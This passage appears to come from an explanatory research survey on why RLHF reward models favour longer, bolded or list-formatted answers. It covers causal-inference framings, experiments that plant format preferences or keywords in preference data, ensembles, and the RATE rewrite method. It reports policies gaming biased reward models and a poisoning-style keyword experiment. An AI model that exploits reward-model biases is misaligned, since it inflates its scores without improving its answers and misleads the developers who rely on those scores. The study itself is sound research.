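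*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that, on this view, states such as obesity and high blood pressure could no longer count as causes, although epidemiologists have long studied them as causes with success. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that the effect of a state doesn't depend on how somebody brings it about. His "do" operation stands for a minimal, hypothetical change that sets one variable and leaves everything else intact. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, but we can still say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is, because the ride responds to the pressure.

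This reply probably doesn't rescue the effect of length on quality. A tyre's pressure is a physical quantity that affects the rest of the car. The number of words affects reading time in much the same way, so "longer answers take longer to read" makes sense without further detail. But an answer's quality depends mostly on which words it contains, and we can't change the length while keeping those words the same. The notation do(L = 2) in the previous section made sense because the example treated wordiness as a separate ingredient that someone could increase.

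Pearl also allows a second operator, which specifies how a change is made as well as its result. Experiments on text estimate something like this, such as the effect of bringing a text to 21 words by adding preamble. Both sides of the dispute accept that such an effect is a legitimate quantity.

The argument's five premises have to concern the same kind of lengthening. Suppose one researcher finds that worked steps raise a reward model's scores, and another finds that readers get nothing from preamble. Both may be right, but it doesn't follow that useless words raise the scores. The edits that matter most are the ones the policy learns to make during training.

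### Counterfactual invariance

Suppose somebody has settled on an edit that should make no difference. Veitch and colleagues define what it means for a model to ignore it. Let X be a text and Z a factor that may influence the text but should not influence the prediction. X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had been z and all else had been the same. To be counterfactually invariant to Z, a model f has to make the same prediction whichever value Z took:

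$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values z and z′, with exceptions allowed only in cases that have probability zero. In one of their examples, a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. If the prediction changes when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!", the model is not invariant to sentiment.

Z has to be something that can affect the text. A word count can't be Z because the text determines it, but a word limit or a writer's habit of padding can. We can therefore ask whether a reward model is invariant to padding.

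The requirement is stricter than an average effect of zero. Reber and colleagues, whose method compares answers rewritten once with answers rewritten twice, measure the average treatment effect of an attribute on the reward:

$$\text{ATE} = E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

Here X is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the answer with and without the attribute. If padding adds a point to the reward for half of all answers and subtracts a point for the other half, the average effect is zero, but the reward model is still not invariant to padding, and optimization could exploit this. Best-of-n sampling, for instance, would tend to keep the padded answers that gained a point.

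Ordinary data contains only one version of each answer, so no one can check invariance in it directly. Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that an invariant predictor must meet in such data, and these depend on why Z and the label are correlated. Suppose the text influences the label, as with the votes. If Z and the label share a common cause and nobody has selected the data, the prediction must be statistically independent of Z. If the correlation comes purely from selection, the prediction must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so a developer has to know which case applies, and even meeting the right condition does not guarantee invariance.

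*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* adopts the simpler condition, that the reward should be independent of non-causal factors such as length. The worked example shows why one should be careful with this. Length L was the sum of informativeness and wordiness. A reward equal to the content signal C ignores padding and is independent of wordiness, as it should be. But developers can count words more easily than they can measure wordiness, and C is correlated with L. A reward that is independent of L would be

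$$C - \tfrac{1}{2}L,$$

which falls by 1 when someone pads an answer by 2. A developer who insisted on independence from length would get a reward model that penalizes it. The reward for a more informative answer would also fall by half, because such answers are longer.

### What the causal graphs assume

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast two causal graphs of reward modelling in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. In the graph they call traditional, the answer causes the artifact, their term for a feature that has nothing to do with the prompt. In their own graph, the intention behind the prompt and a hidden artifact both cause the answer, and the artifact is independent of the intention.

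The first graph suits a word count, which depends on the finished text, while the second suits a habit of padding, which exists before the text does. Neither suits length in general very well, because some prompts need longer answers than others. Writing a proof usually takes more words than naming the capital of France.

Both of Lu and colleagues' graphs, and the one in the factored representation paper, also omit the writer's knowledge, which is the common cause the causal Goodhart account relies on. The graphs can still be useful for training a reward model, but this omission means that they assume length is irrelevant and provide no evidence for it.

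### Partly informative features

A feature of a text can be linked to its quality in two ways at once. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. Enthusiasm might also go with helpfulness because people who buy books write more positive reviews and are quicker to mark a review as helpful. A model that ignored enthusiasm altogether would have to ignore the extra detail as well as the correlation that comes from book buyers. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide which links are spurious in a given application.

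Length, similarly, is described by Lamparth and colleagues as contributing directly to quality through comprehensiveness, and as also being connected to it through hedging, flattery and verbosity. They define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward no longer depends on it once we know the prompt and all the other features on a chosen list. Whether length is spurious can therefore depend on the list. If the list includes the number of correct and relevant facts, the expected reward may no longer depend on length, which would make length spurious. If the list contains only length, bold text and tone, length serves as a proxy for the number of such facts, and the definition classes it as relevant.

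Their definition also assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which is often untrue of text. For example, they note that the length of an answer limits how many exclamation marks it can have. The same is true of bullet points and headings, since a five-word answer can't contain ten headings.

If length is partly informative, premise 3 is too strong. A more plausible version is that the policy's added words improve the answer by less than they raise its score. For example, if 100 added words raise the score by 0.5 points but the improvement in the answer justifies only 0.1, then four-fifths of the extra reward does not reflect a better answer. This weaker premise still supports the causal account, but it makes the remedy less obvious, because a penalty that removed all the reward for length would also remove the part that reflects real improvement.

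### Gaming and improvement

The same distinction arises when people respond to a score. *Strategic Classification*, a 2015 paper on people who adapt to an algorithm's decisions, defines gaming as using methods that give an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules. It connects the problem to Goodhart's law and designs algorithms that are robust to gaming.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, object that work on strategic classification often treats every response to a classifier as gaming. They distinguish gaming from improvement. In both, a person changes something and gets a better prediction, but only improvement also makes the thing being predicted better.

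The main example is a software company that favours job applicants with many open-source contributions, so applicants contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company's rule has improved its applicants. If contributions only indicate skill that people already have, the rule has increased contributions without making anyone a better engineer. The company's existing data could look identical in both cases.

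This is why causal features are safer to reward. If correct worked steps help readers, a policy rewarded for them will give better answers by adding more. But rewarding them is not completely safe, because the twentieth worked step may not help anybody, and a reward model that can't distinguish correct steps from merely plausible ones will reward both.

It would be convenient if developers could simply check whether a reward uses non-causal features, but Miller and colleagues show that this check can mislead. In their example, a feature X improves quality Y, and quality produces a second feature Z:

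$$Y = X + \text{noise}, \qquad Z = Y + \text{noise}$$

The score depends only on Z, which has no effect on quality. What people do then depends on their costs. Let a and b be the amounts by which they raise X and Z. If the cost is (a² + b²)/2, they raise Z by 1 and leave X alone, which is gaming. But if the cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^2 - ab + 1.25\,b^2\right),$$

then raising both features together is cheaper than paying for each separately. The best response is to raise Z by 1 and X by 0.5, and quality rises by 0.5.

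A student who has to fill five pages may do some extra reading, since it is hard to fill them without content. Rewarding length could likewise lead a policy to add content, if longer answers with more content were the easiest kind to reach. A KL penalty is smallest for shifts towards answers the starting policy already writes fairly often. Whether those answers contain worked steps or preamble depends on that policy, so we can't find out by studying the reward model alone.

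Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which. But the way people respond to a rule sometimes provides evidence about those causes. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision-maker who learns which features matter by watching what happens when people change them. A developer could do something similar by deliberately rewarding length and checking whether the longer answers are better.

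### Three effects of one edit

Even a well-specified edit can change at least three things that people often confuse: the reward model's score, a human rater's judgement and the true quality of the answer. Premise 2 is about the reward model's score, and premise 3 is about true quality.

Take the edit that adds preamble to the paint answer. The table shows some possible results.

| Reward model's score | Human rating | True quality | Likely explanation |
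|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | The reward model has a bias that raters don't share, as causal Goodhart would predict |
| Rises | Rises | Unchanged | The reward model has learned a preference that raters really have |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The edit deserves a reward, at least at this length |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | If training adds preamble anyway, the cause lies elsewhere |

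The first two rows are easy to confuse if one tests only the reward model, but they need different remedies. In the first, training the reward model better on the same labels might help. In the second, the reward model has learned the labels correctly, so the developer would need different labels or different raters.

Separating a human rating from true quality requires a standard other than the rating. For the paint question, that could be whether people bought the right amount. Many questions have no such test, and a developer may decide that quality just means what users prefer. The second row of the table is then impossible, and a preference for preamble is no longer a mistake. No experiment on edited answers can settle which definition to use.

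## How a correlation in preference data becomes a bias in the reward model

According to Premise 1, longer answers tend to win in preference data because something else makes them both longer and better. Counting words is enough to check whether longer answers win. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the preferred and rejected answers in four large datasets.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Difference |
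|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | Chatbot users | 192 words | 160 words | 20% |
| RLHFlow-Preference | A mixture | 167 words | 140 words | 19% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 words | 175 words | 13% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 words | 239 words | 36% |

Bold text and lists were also generally more common in the preferred answers, and the differences tended to be larger where GPT-4 was the judge. UltraFeedback was an exception. GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately in that dataset, and Zhang and colleagues think this reduced the influence of format.

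The link with length can be weaker than in any of these datasets. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest candidate was chosen for 31% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance.

These averages don't show why longer answers win. The labeller may prefer length or formatting for their own sake, and GPT-4 does seem to prefer formatting. When Zhang and colleagues removed the bold text from 200 answers, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 80% of the pairs, rated 19% as ties and preferred the plain version in 1%. In another case, GPT-4 ranked one calculation of a building's shadow below a more rigorous one, then reversed the order after the researchers added bold text to the weaker answer. So at least part of the correlation in GPT-4's labels probably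 comes from GPT-4's own preferences, and premise 1 is too simple for that data.

### Stronger models may write more

Most of these datasets compare answers from different models. LMSYS-Arena covers more than 70, and UltraFeedback uses four for each prompt. If stronger models also write longer answers, the identity of the model is a common cause of length and quality, so the two are correlated across models even if they are unrelated among any one model's answers.

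Suppose a strong model's answers average 250 words and a weak model's 150, both with a standard deviation of 50. The strong model wins 80% of their comparisons, whatever the lengths of the two answers. Its answer will be the longer one in 92% of pairs, so the longer answer wins with probability

$$0.92 \times 0.8 + 0.08 \times 0.2 \approx 0.75.$$

If both answers come from the same model, the longer one wins half the time. A reward model trained on pairs from a mix of models could learn to score longer answers higher, and then do the same when comparing a single policy's answers, where length doesn't predict which one is preferred.

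*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined training data in which every pair contains answers from two different models. Length predicted which answer was preferred in pairs from the Qwen and Gemma model families, but not in pairs from Olmo2. A simple classifier could also easily tell the models' answers apart by style, so balancing the lengths would not remove every shortcut.

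*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) was an early study that drew length as a confounder in a causal diagram. It scored 4,000 answers from a single model and found that reward rose strongly with length. The paper took this as evidence of bias but didn't check whether the longer answers were better, so the result doesn't establish premise 2.

Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at revealing such a shortcut. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) points out that if 80% of winning answers are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting tokens. The model would do just as well on new pairs from the same source.

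In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured how correlation between two features affects a reward model's accuracy. They took UltraFeedback answers with separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and labelled pairs of answers with a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight. They then varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data, which was 0.63 in the full dataset. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only slightly on pairs similar to the training data, from 69.3% to 67.6%, but fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was negative. Both features counted towards the labels, so the experiment concerns the difficulty of separating correlated features rather than spurious features specifically.

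### The formats that existing models favour

To see whether format itself affects reward models, Zhang and colleagues took the test they had used on GPT-4 and repeated it on other models. For each pattern, they collected 200 answers that contained it, removed it, and counted how often the original beat the edited version, with a tie as half a win. If the pattern has no effect on a model's ratings, the original should win about 50% of the time.

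| Model | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50% or 82% | 26.5% | 72% |

The paper gives two different figures for Zephyr's lists. The list results are also harder to interpret than the results for bold text, because removing a list usually changes the wording too.

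Zhang and colleagues connect these preferences to the training data, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) later did for the Skywork reward models. The preferences only partly match the data. FsfairX, trained on RLHFlow-Preference, disfavours exclamation marks, and they were slightly rarer in that dataset's preferred answers (15.4% against 15.9%), but half a percentage point seems too small to explain a win rate of 28.5%. Zephyr, trained on UltraFeedback, favours exclamation marks even though they were also rarer in that dataset's preferred answers (22.5% against 24.0%). Something besides the raw correlation must be involved.

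### Planting a preference for lists and bold text

Zhang and colleagues changed the training data directly, because existing models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what caused their biases. They started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, deleted every pair containing the pattern under study, and added a few pairs in which an answer with the pattern was preferred to the same answer without it. They then trained a new reward model on each mixture, starting from Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-it.

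| Share of planted pairs | Bold version wins, after planting bold | List version wins, after planting lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not given | 79.5% |

A share of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have such a large effect because the two answers in a planted pair have the same content, so only the format can explain the label. The remaining data contained no examples of the format, and therefore no cases where an answer using it was rejected. Natural data would contain some rejected answers with lists.

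Since only the planted pairs changed, the experiment is good evidence that a correlation in the data is enough to create a bias. But the planted correlation is the kind an annotator who likes lists would produce. The lists in these pairs did not accompany better content, so the experiment doesn't test a correlation that comes from a common cause.

Removing formatted pairs from the training data shows how naturally occurring correlations affect a reward model. A model trained on the full set of UltraFeedback pairs favoured bold text in 89% of tests and lists in 92.5%. Deleting every pair with either format lowered these figures to 49% and 52.5%. But it also removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on the hard chat questions of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, dropped from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues reduced the bias by nearly as much without that loss by training a reward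 model with two outputs, one for quality and one to absorb the effect of format.

The 57.5% for bold in the table is weak evidence that the bias has another source. That reward model had seen no bold text in its preference data, but 57.5% is 115 wins in 200, and chance alone would produce a result at least that far from 50% about one time in 25. The 49% in the later deletion experiment is evidence against another source.

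### A common cause in the data

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) gave answer quality and a keyword a common cause by training a language model to write two kinds of answer to certain prompts, good ones that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that didn't. The keyword itself didn't make the answers better. When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword in 79% of cases.

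GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41% of pairs only the winner mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the loser did. With human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices learned to reward the keyword. In 77% of 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher, whereas GPT-4.1 itself preferred the version without it.

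This supports the step from premise 1 to premise 2 better than the planted lists do, because the labels rewarded quality and the reward model still learned to favor the keyword that correlated with it. Hahm and colleagues also weakened the correlation. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 sampling raised their share from 11% to 33%. When answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, the share did not rise.

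In a further test, they mixed pairs with the keyword correlation into ordinary preference data. The bias appeared when these pairs made up 5% of the total, several times the share that Zhang and colleagues needed for lists. The features and measurements differ, so the gap may mean little, but it would be expected if reward models learn to rely less on the keyword when pairs also differ in quality.

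The experiment shows that a common cause can produce a bias. Because it used a keyword planted by training rather than length, it doesn't show how much of the length bias in ordinary reward models arises this way.

### Pretraining and the choice of base model

A reward model also starts with what its base model has learned. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, with the same preference data and settings. They scored every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

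The Llama reward models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", and the Gemma ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models differed in the same way. Preference training narrowed the gap early on, but with about 77,000 pairs, the gap stopped narrowing a third of the way through training. Closing most of it took around 100,000 pairs, and even then, reward models built on Qwen still differed from both.

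These results concern values, not formatting. But when Christian and colleagues compared how likely the chat versions of Llama and Gemma were to begin with each token, the token that most distinguished Gemma was the double asterisk that starts bold text, ahead of "Love". Base models can therefore differ in formatting habits before reward training begins, though the researchers did not test whether the reward models inherited this difference.

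Any bias left after deleting bold text from the preference data might come from Llama-3-8B-it's earlier training. It need not come from pretraining, since Meta had also trained the model on its own preference data.

### What policies did with the biased reward models

Zhang and colleagues next used the reward model with planted preferences for both bold text and lists to train policies, comparing offline direct preference optimization (DPO), iterative DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Both forms of DPO train the policy on pairs of answers, here the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest out of five. Offline DPO takes all its answers from the starting policy, while iterative DPO collects new answers from the updated policy, here over three rounds. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, also learns from the current policy's answers.

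| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

The methods that kept collecting new answers increased bold text far more than offline DPO did. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts had about the same effect as offline DPO on 60,000. This makes sense if each round raises the share of formatted answers available to the next. Bold text was so rare at the start that a method limited to the starting policy's answers had few bolded examples to learn from.

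Heavy use of bold text and lists also appeared without the planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured two existing models that were built from the same starting model but used reward models trained on larger collections of preference data. The one trained with iterative DPO used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy in the table, and the one trained with PPO used lists in 57.4%.

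The best-of-n experiment used a different policy, Llama-3-8B-it, which already formatted heavily. With the doubly biased reward model, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained after the deletions. This doesn't prove that a bias remained, because Llama's formatted answers may have been better on average. Hahm and colleagues found such an effect when they ran best-of-n sampling with four outside reward models that all preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. The keyword still became more common, because the answers from their specially trained model were better when they contained it.

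To separate the two effects, Hahm and colleagues used PPO to train two ordinary models against the biased reward model. These models' answers with "AI" were no better than their other answers. The share of answers containing "AI" still rose from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B. A correlation in one model's answers had therefore made other models use the keyword more often, even though their own answers lacked that correlation. The effect was much smaller than in the model with the built-in correlation, where PPO raised the share from 19% to 100%.

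Hahm and colleagues also retrained the reward model on comparisons of the policy's newer answers. By the fifth round, the keyword spread much more slowly. Most of the new pairs had "AI" in both answers, so it no longer predicted which would win. But answer quality also improved more slowly.

### Errors that reward models share

If reward models went wrong mainly through independent noise, averaging several of them should help a great deal. Suppose each of k reward models has a shared error b and an error of its own, $e_i$. The average has the error

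$$b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i.$$

With five models, the typical size of the independent part falls to about 45% of what it was, while b stays the same.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on a large scale. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and turned each copy into five reward models for each task. The reward models had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 candidates more than half the time. Many of their errors were therefore not shared, so averaging their scores helped. With best-of-n sampling on a task of summarizing Reddit posts, answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time. Answers chosen by an average of five with different pretraining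 seeds did so 90% of the time.

Averaging did not remove every error. Reinforcement learning against the five-model average doubled the length of the summaries, and training against the individual models also lengthened them substantially. In the data, people had preferred only slightly longer summaries. Copying from the original post also doubled. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later explained this mathematically. As more reward models are added, the resulting policy converges on the one their average reward would produce, which keeps any bias the models share.

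A misleading correlation in the preference data would explain well why reward models share errors, because they all learn from it, whereas independent noise would not. Random mistakes in the labels are harder to rule out, since all the models train on them, but over thousands of pairs they should mostly cancel out and not favour longer answers in particular.

Shared errors also have other possible explanations. If annotators like long summaries, every reward model will learn that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policies moved far from the training data, to answers where all the reward models extrapolated wrongly in the same direction, which is extremal Goodhart.

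Lists fit premise 1 least well. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies to be helpful, using comparisons of answers that all came from one model, so differences between models could not have created a correlation. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. Yet roughly half of the policy's answers contained them after training against the average of five reward models, and the same happened with three of the five used individually. The five differed only in their random seeds, so the split between them suggests that pretraining had some influence.

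Rounding could still mask a small correlation. The reward models trained on about 22,000 pairs, so a difference of half a percentage point would mean about 110 more lists among the preferred answers. In the experiment with planted pairs, adding at most about 100 raised the win rate of lists from 51% to 71.5%. The two answers in each planted pair differed only in format, however, so natural pairs would probably have a weaker effect.

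## Estimating a feature's effect on reward by rewriting answers twice

The experiments with planted pairs and keywords changed the data that reward models learned from. Testing premise 2 on an existing reward model requires changing one feature of an answer, leaving the rest alone and comparing the scores. Reber and colleagues presented a method for this, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It uses a language model to rewrite each answer twice. When they tried it on existing reward models, length had a much smaller effect on the scores than a simpler measurement suggested.

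### Comparing answers that already exist

The simpler measurement divides a set of scored answers into long and short ones and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \text{average score of long answers} - \text{average score of short answers}$$

The naive estimator, as Reber and colleagues call it, is the average score of answers with a feature minus the average score of answers without it. Suppose there are 100 long answers, 80 of them informative, and 100 short answers, 30 of them informative. A reward model gives every informative answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0, whatever its length. The naive estimate of the effect of length is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, although padding an answer would not change its score.

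The same mistake can make a reward model that scores only length appear to reward information. Suppose the model gives 1 to every long answer and 0 to every short one. Of the 110 informative answers, 80 are long, compared with 20 of the 90 others, so the naive estimate of the effect of being informative is 0.73 − 0.22 = 0.51. Collecting more answers from the same source would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

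Correlations between length and score have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 for three reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2, including two whose training was supposed to remove length bias. On their own, these correlations could mean that the models favour length or that they favour something longer answers tend to contain.

### Treated and untreated answers

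The average treatment effect, or ATE, avoids this problem because it compares two versions of the same answer, Y(1) with the feature and Y(0) without it. Two related averages each cover only some of the answers, with W = 1 for an answer that originally had the feature and W = 0 for one that did not:

$$\text{ATT} = E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 1]$$

$$\text{ATU} = E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 0]$$

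The last letters of ATT and ATU stand for "treated" and "untreated", terms borrowed from medicine. For length, the ATT is the average reward that long answers would lose if someone shortened them, and the ATU is the average reward that short answers would gain if someone lengthened them. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group. If three-quarters of the answers are short, with an ATU of 0.4 and an ATT of zero, the ATE is 0.3.

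These quantities can differ a lot, so it matters which one a study reports. The ATU is probably closest to premise 2, because training usually starts from a policy with shorter answers and makes them longer.

### What else changes in one rewrite

A dataset contains only one version of each answer, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the missing version. For length, they told it to make the answer longer or shorter, "but change *nothing* else". Rewriting 25,000 film reviews, and then rewriting the rewrites, cost about $60.

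Besides changing the length, GPT-4o removed stray HTML tags, corrected spelling, and gave casual writing a neater layout and a slightly more formal tone. If a reward model rewards tidy writing, a rewritten answer will score higher for reasons unrelated to length.

Averaging over both groups removes some of this error. Let τ be the true effect of the feature, and suppose that tidiness simply adds to the score. It contributes $u_1$ on average to the original answers with the feature, $u_0$ to those without it, and m to anything GPT-4o has rewritten. Comparing originals with their rewrites then gives

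$$\text{with the feature: } \tau + u_1 - m, \qquad \text{without it: } \tau + m - u_0.$$

If the groups are equally large, the average is

$$\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1 - u_0).$$

One rewrite is therefore enough to estimate the ATE if both groups were equally tidy before rewriting, though it still gives the wrong ATT and ATU. Otherwise, the ATE estimate includes half the original difference in tidiness. This bias is plausible for length, because people who write long forum answers may well take more care over spelling too.

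Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, also found that naive estimates from experiments with generated text were substantially biased, because a text always combines the feature under study with other features. They corrected for those other features statistically, whereas RATE does so with a second rewrite.

### Comparing two rewrites

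GPT-4o shortens a long answer, then lengthens the shortened version. RATE compares the scores of these two rewrites and leaves out the original's score. Since GPT-4o has tidied both versions, any reward for tidiness should cancel on average.

Reber and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that should not matter: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They scrambled the spelling of 30% of the words in reviews that started with a vowel and left the other reviews unchanged. FsfairX, one of the reward models from the formatting tests in the previous section, then scored the originals and the rewrites. Two of the paper's examples show the calculation.

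| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for some veteran film stars, with added typos | Starts with "It": −7.6 | Starts with "Great": −5.6 | Starts with "It": −5.6 |
| A complaint about *The Zombie Chronicles*, without added typos | Starts with "My": −5.2 | Starts with "An": −5.2 | Starts with "My": −5.1 |

Each estimate is the score of the version that starts with a vowel minus the score of the version that does not. Comparing the originals with the first rewrites gives

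$$\frac{(-7.6 - (-5.6)) + (-5.2 - (-5.2))}{2} = \frac{-2.0 + 0}{2} = -1.0.$$

Comparing the first rewrites with the second ones gives

$$\frac{(-5.6 - (-5.6)) + (-5.2 - (-5.1))}{2} = \frac{0 - 0.1}{2} = -0.05.$$

The first review gained 2 points when GPT-4o corrected its spelling, and using a single rewrite would attribute that gain to the loss of the initial vowel. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score did not change. The naive estimate from these two originals would be −2.4.

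Research outside reward modelling also supports comparing rewrites with other rewrites. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer to 14.1% of the questions. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone isn't evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. Yang and colleagues still found a clear gender bias when they applied the same comparison to a task in which models infer occupations from short biographies.

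### When the incidental changes do not cancel

RATE depends on two assumptions. The first is that GPT-4o makes the same incidental changes, on average, whether it adds or removes the feature. The second is that those changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the feature.

To state this precisely, Reber and colleagues describe an answer by the feature W, the properties Z that rewriting leaves alone, such as its topic, and the properties ξ that rewriting may change, such as its grammar. They assume that the reward is a sum of two parts:

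$$R = R_{W,Z}(X, W, Z) + R_{\xi}(X, \xi)$$

Take an answer that originally had the feature. The first rewrite removes it and the second restores it, so the difference in score is

$$\left[R_{W,Z}(X, 1, Z) + R_{\xi}(X, \xi'')\right] - \left[R_{W,Z}(X, 0, Z) + R_{\xi}(X, \xi')\right],$$

where ξ′ and ξ″ are the incidental properties of the first and second rewrites. If both come from the same distribution, their contributions are equal on average and drop out. What remains is the effect of the feature. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimates are then correct on average, with a typical error that shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of answers.

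Lengthening could easily violate the assumption about direction. Suppose GPT-4o adds a useful example whenever it lengthens an answer and deletes one whenever it shortens one. If a reward model ignores length but gives 0.3 points for the example, RATE will estimate the effect of length as 0.3. This is partly the old problem that adding preamble and adding a worked step are different treatments, even though both lengthen the answer.

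The error can also go the other way if GPT-4o lengthens text in a way that the reward model scores poorly. One reply in ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, reads "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?" GPT-4o's longer version asks about "the last occasion on which you drew a comparison". The reward model ArmoRM gave the original 0.14, the longer version 0.12 and the shortened rewrite of that version 0.16. RATE counts the 0.04 difference between the two rewrites as a penalty for length, but the stilted wording could explain it just as well. If GPT-4o often pads text like this, RATE could miss a real preference for longer answers.

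Additivity would fail if the effect of length depended on layout. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for extra length when an answer has paragraphs, but subtracts 0.2 when it is an unbroken block of text. If half the original answers are unbroken blocks, the average effect of length is zero. But GPT-4o puts paragraph breaks into everything it rewrites, so RATE would estimate the effect at 0.2. This estimate might be more useful than the true average for predicting what a policy will learn, because a policy's answers are usually closer in layout to GPT-4o's than to a forum user's.

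The first rewrite can also remove content that the second does not restore. In one example testing helpfulness, a user had asked for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original answer listed five. GPT-4o made it less helpful by cutting it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When asked to make that version more helpful, it wrote a friendlier introduction but listed no songs. ArmoRM scored the three versions 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068, so the estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.043 with one rewrite and 0.009 with two. The single-rewrite estimate is probably closer to the truth here, because the songs made the original answer helpful.

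This kind of loss may be less of a problem for length. If shortening removes facts and lengthening then adds only words, RATE compares the shortened answer with a padded version of it, which is the comparison Premise 2 is about.

Another option is to compare two rewrites without undoing either. For emoji and unnecessary detail, *BiasReducer* takes the change caused by the rewrite that targets the feature and subtracts the change caused by a matched control rewrite. Both rewrites can start from the original, so a mistake in one does not carry over to the other.

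### Tests on problems with a known answer

Reber and colleagues repeated the vowel test with different amounts of misspelling. As the share of misspelled words rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, which is almost certainly correct.

In a test involving length, the researchers replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Making a review longer should not make it more positive. They drew several samples of about 9,000 reviews, in which the correlation between length and sentiment ranged from none to perfect, where every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed greatly from sample to sample. Estimates from single rewrites were close to zero but became more negative as the correlation grew, while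 those from double rewrites stayed near zero.

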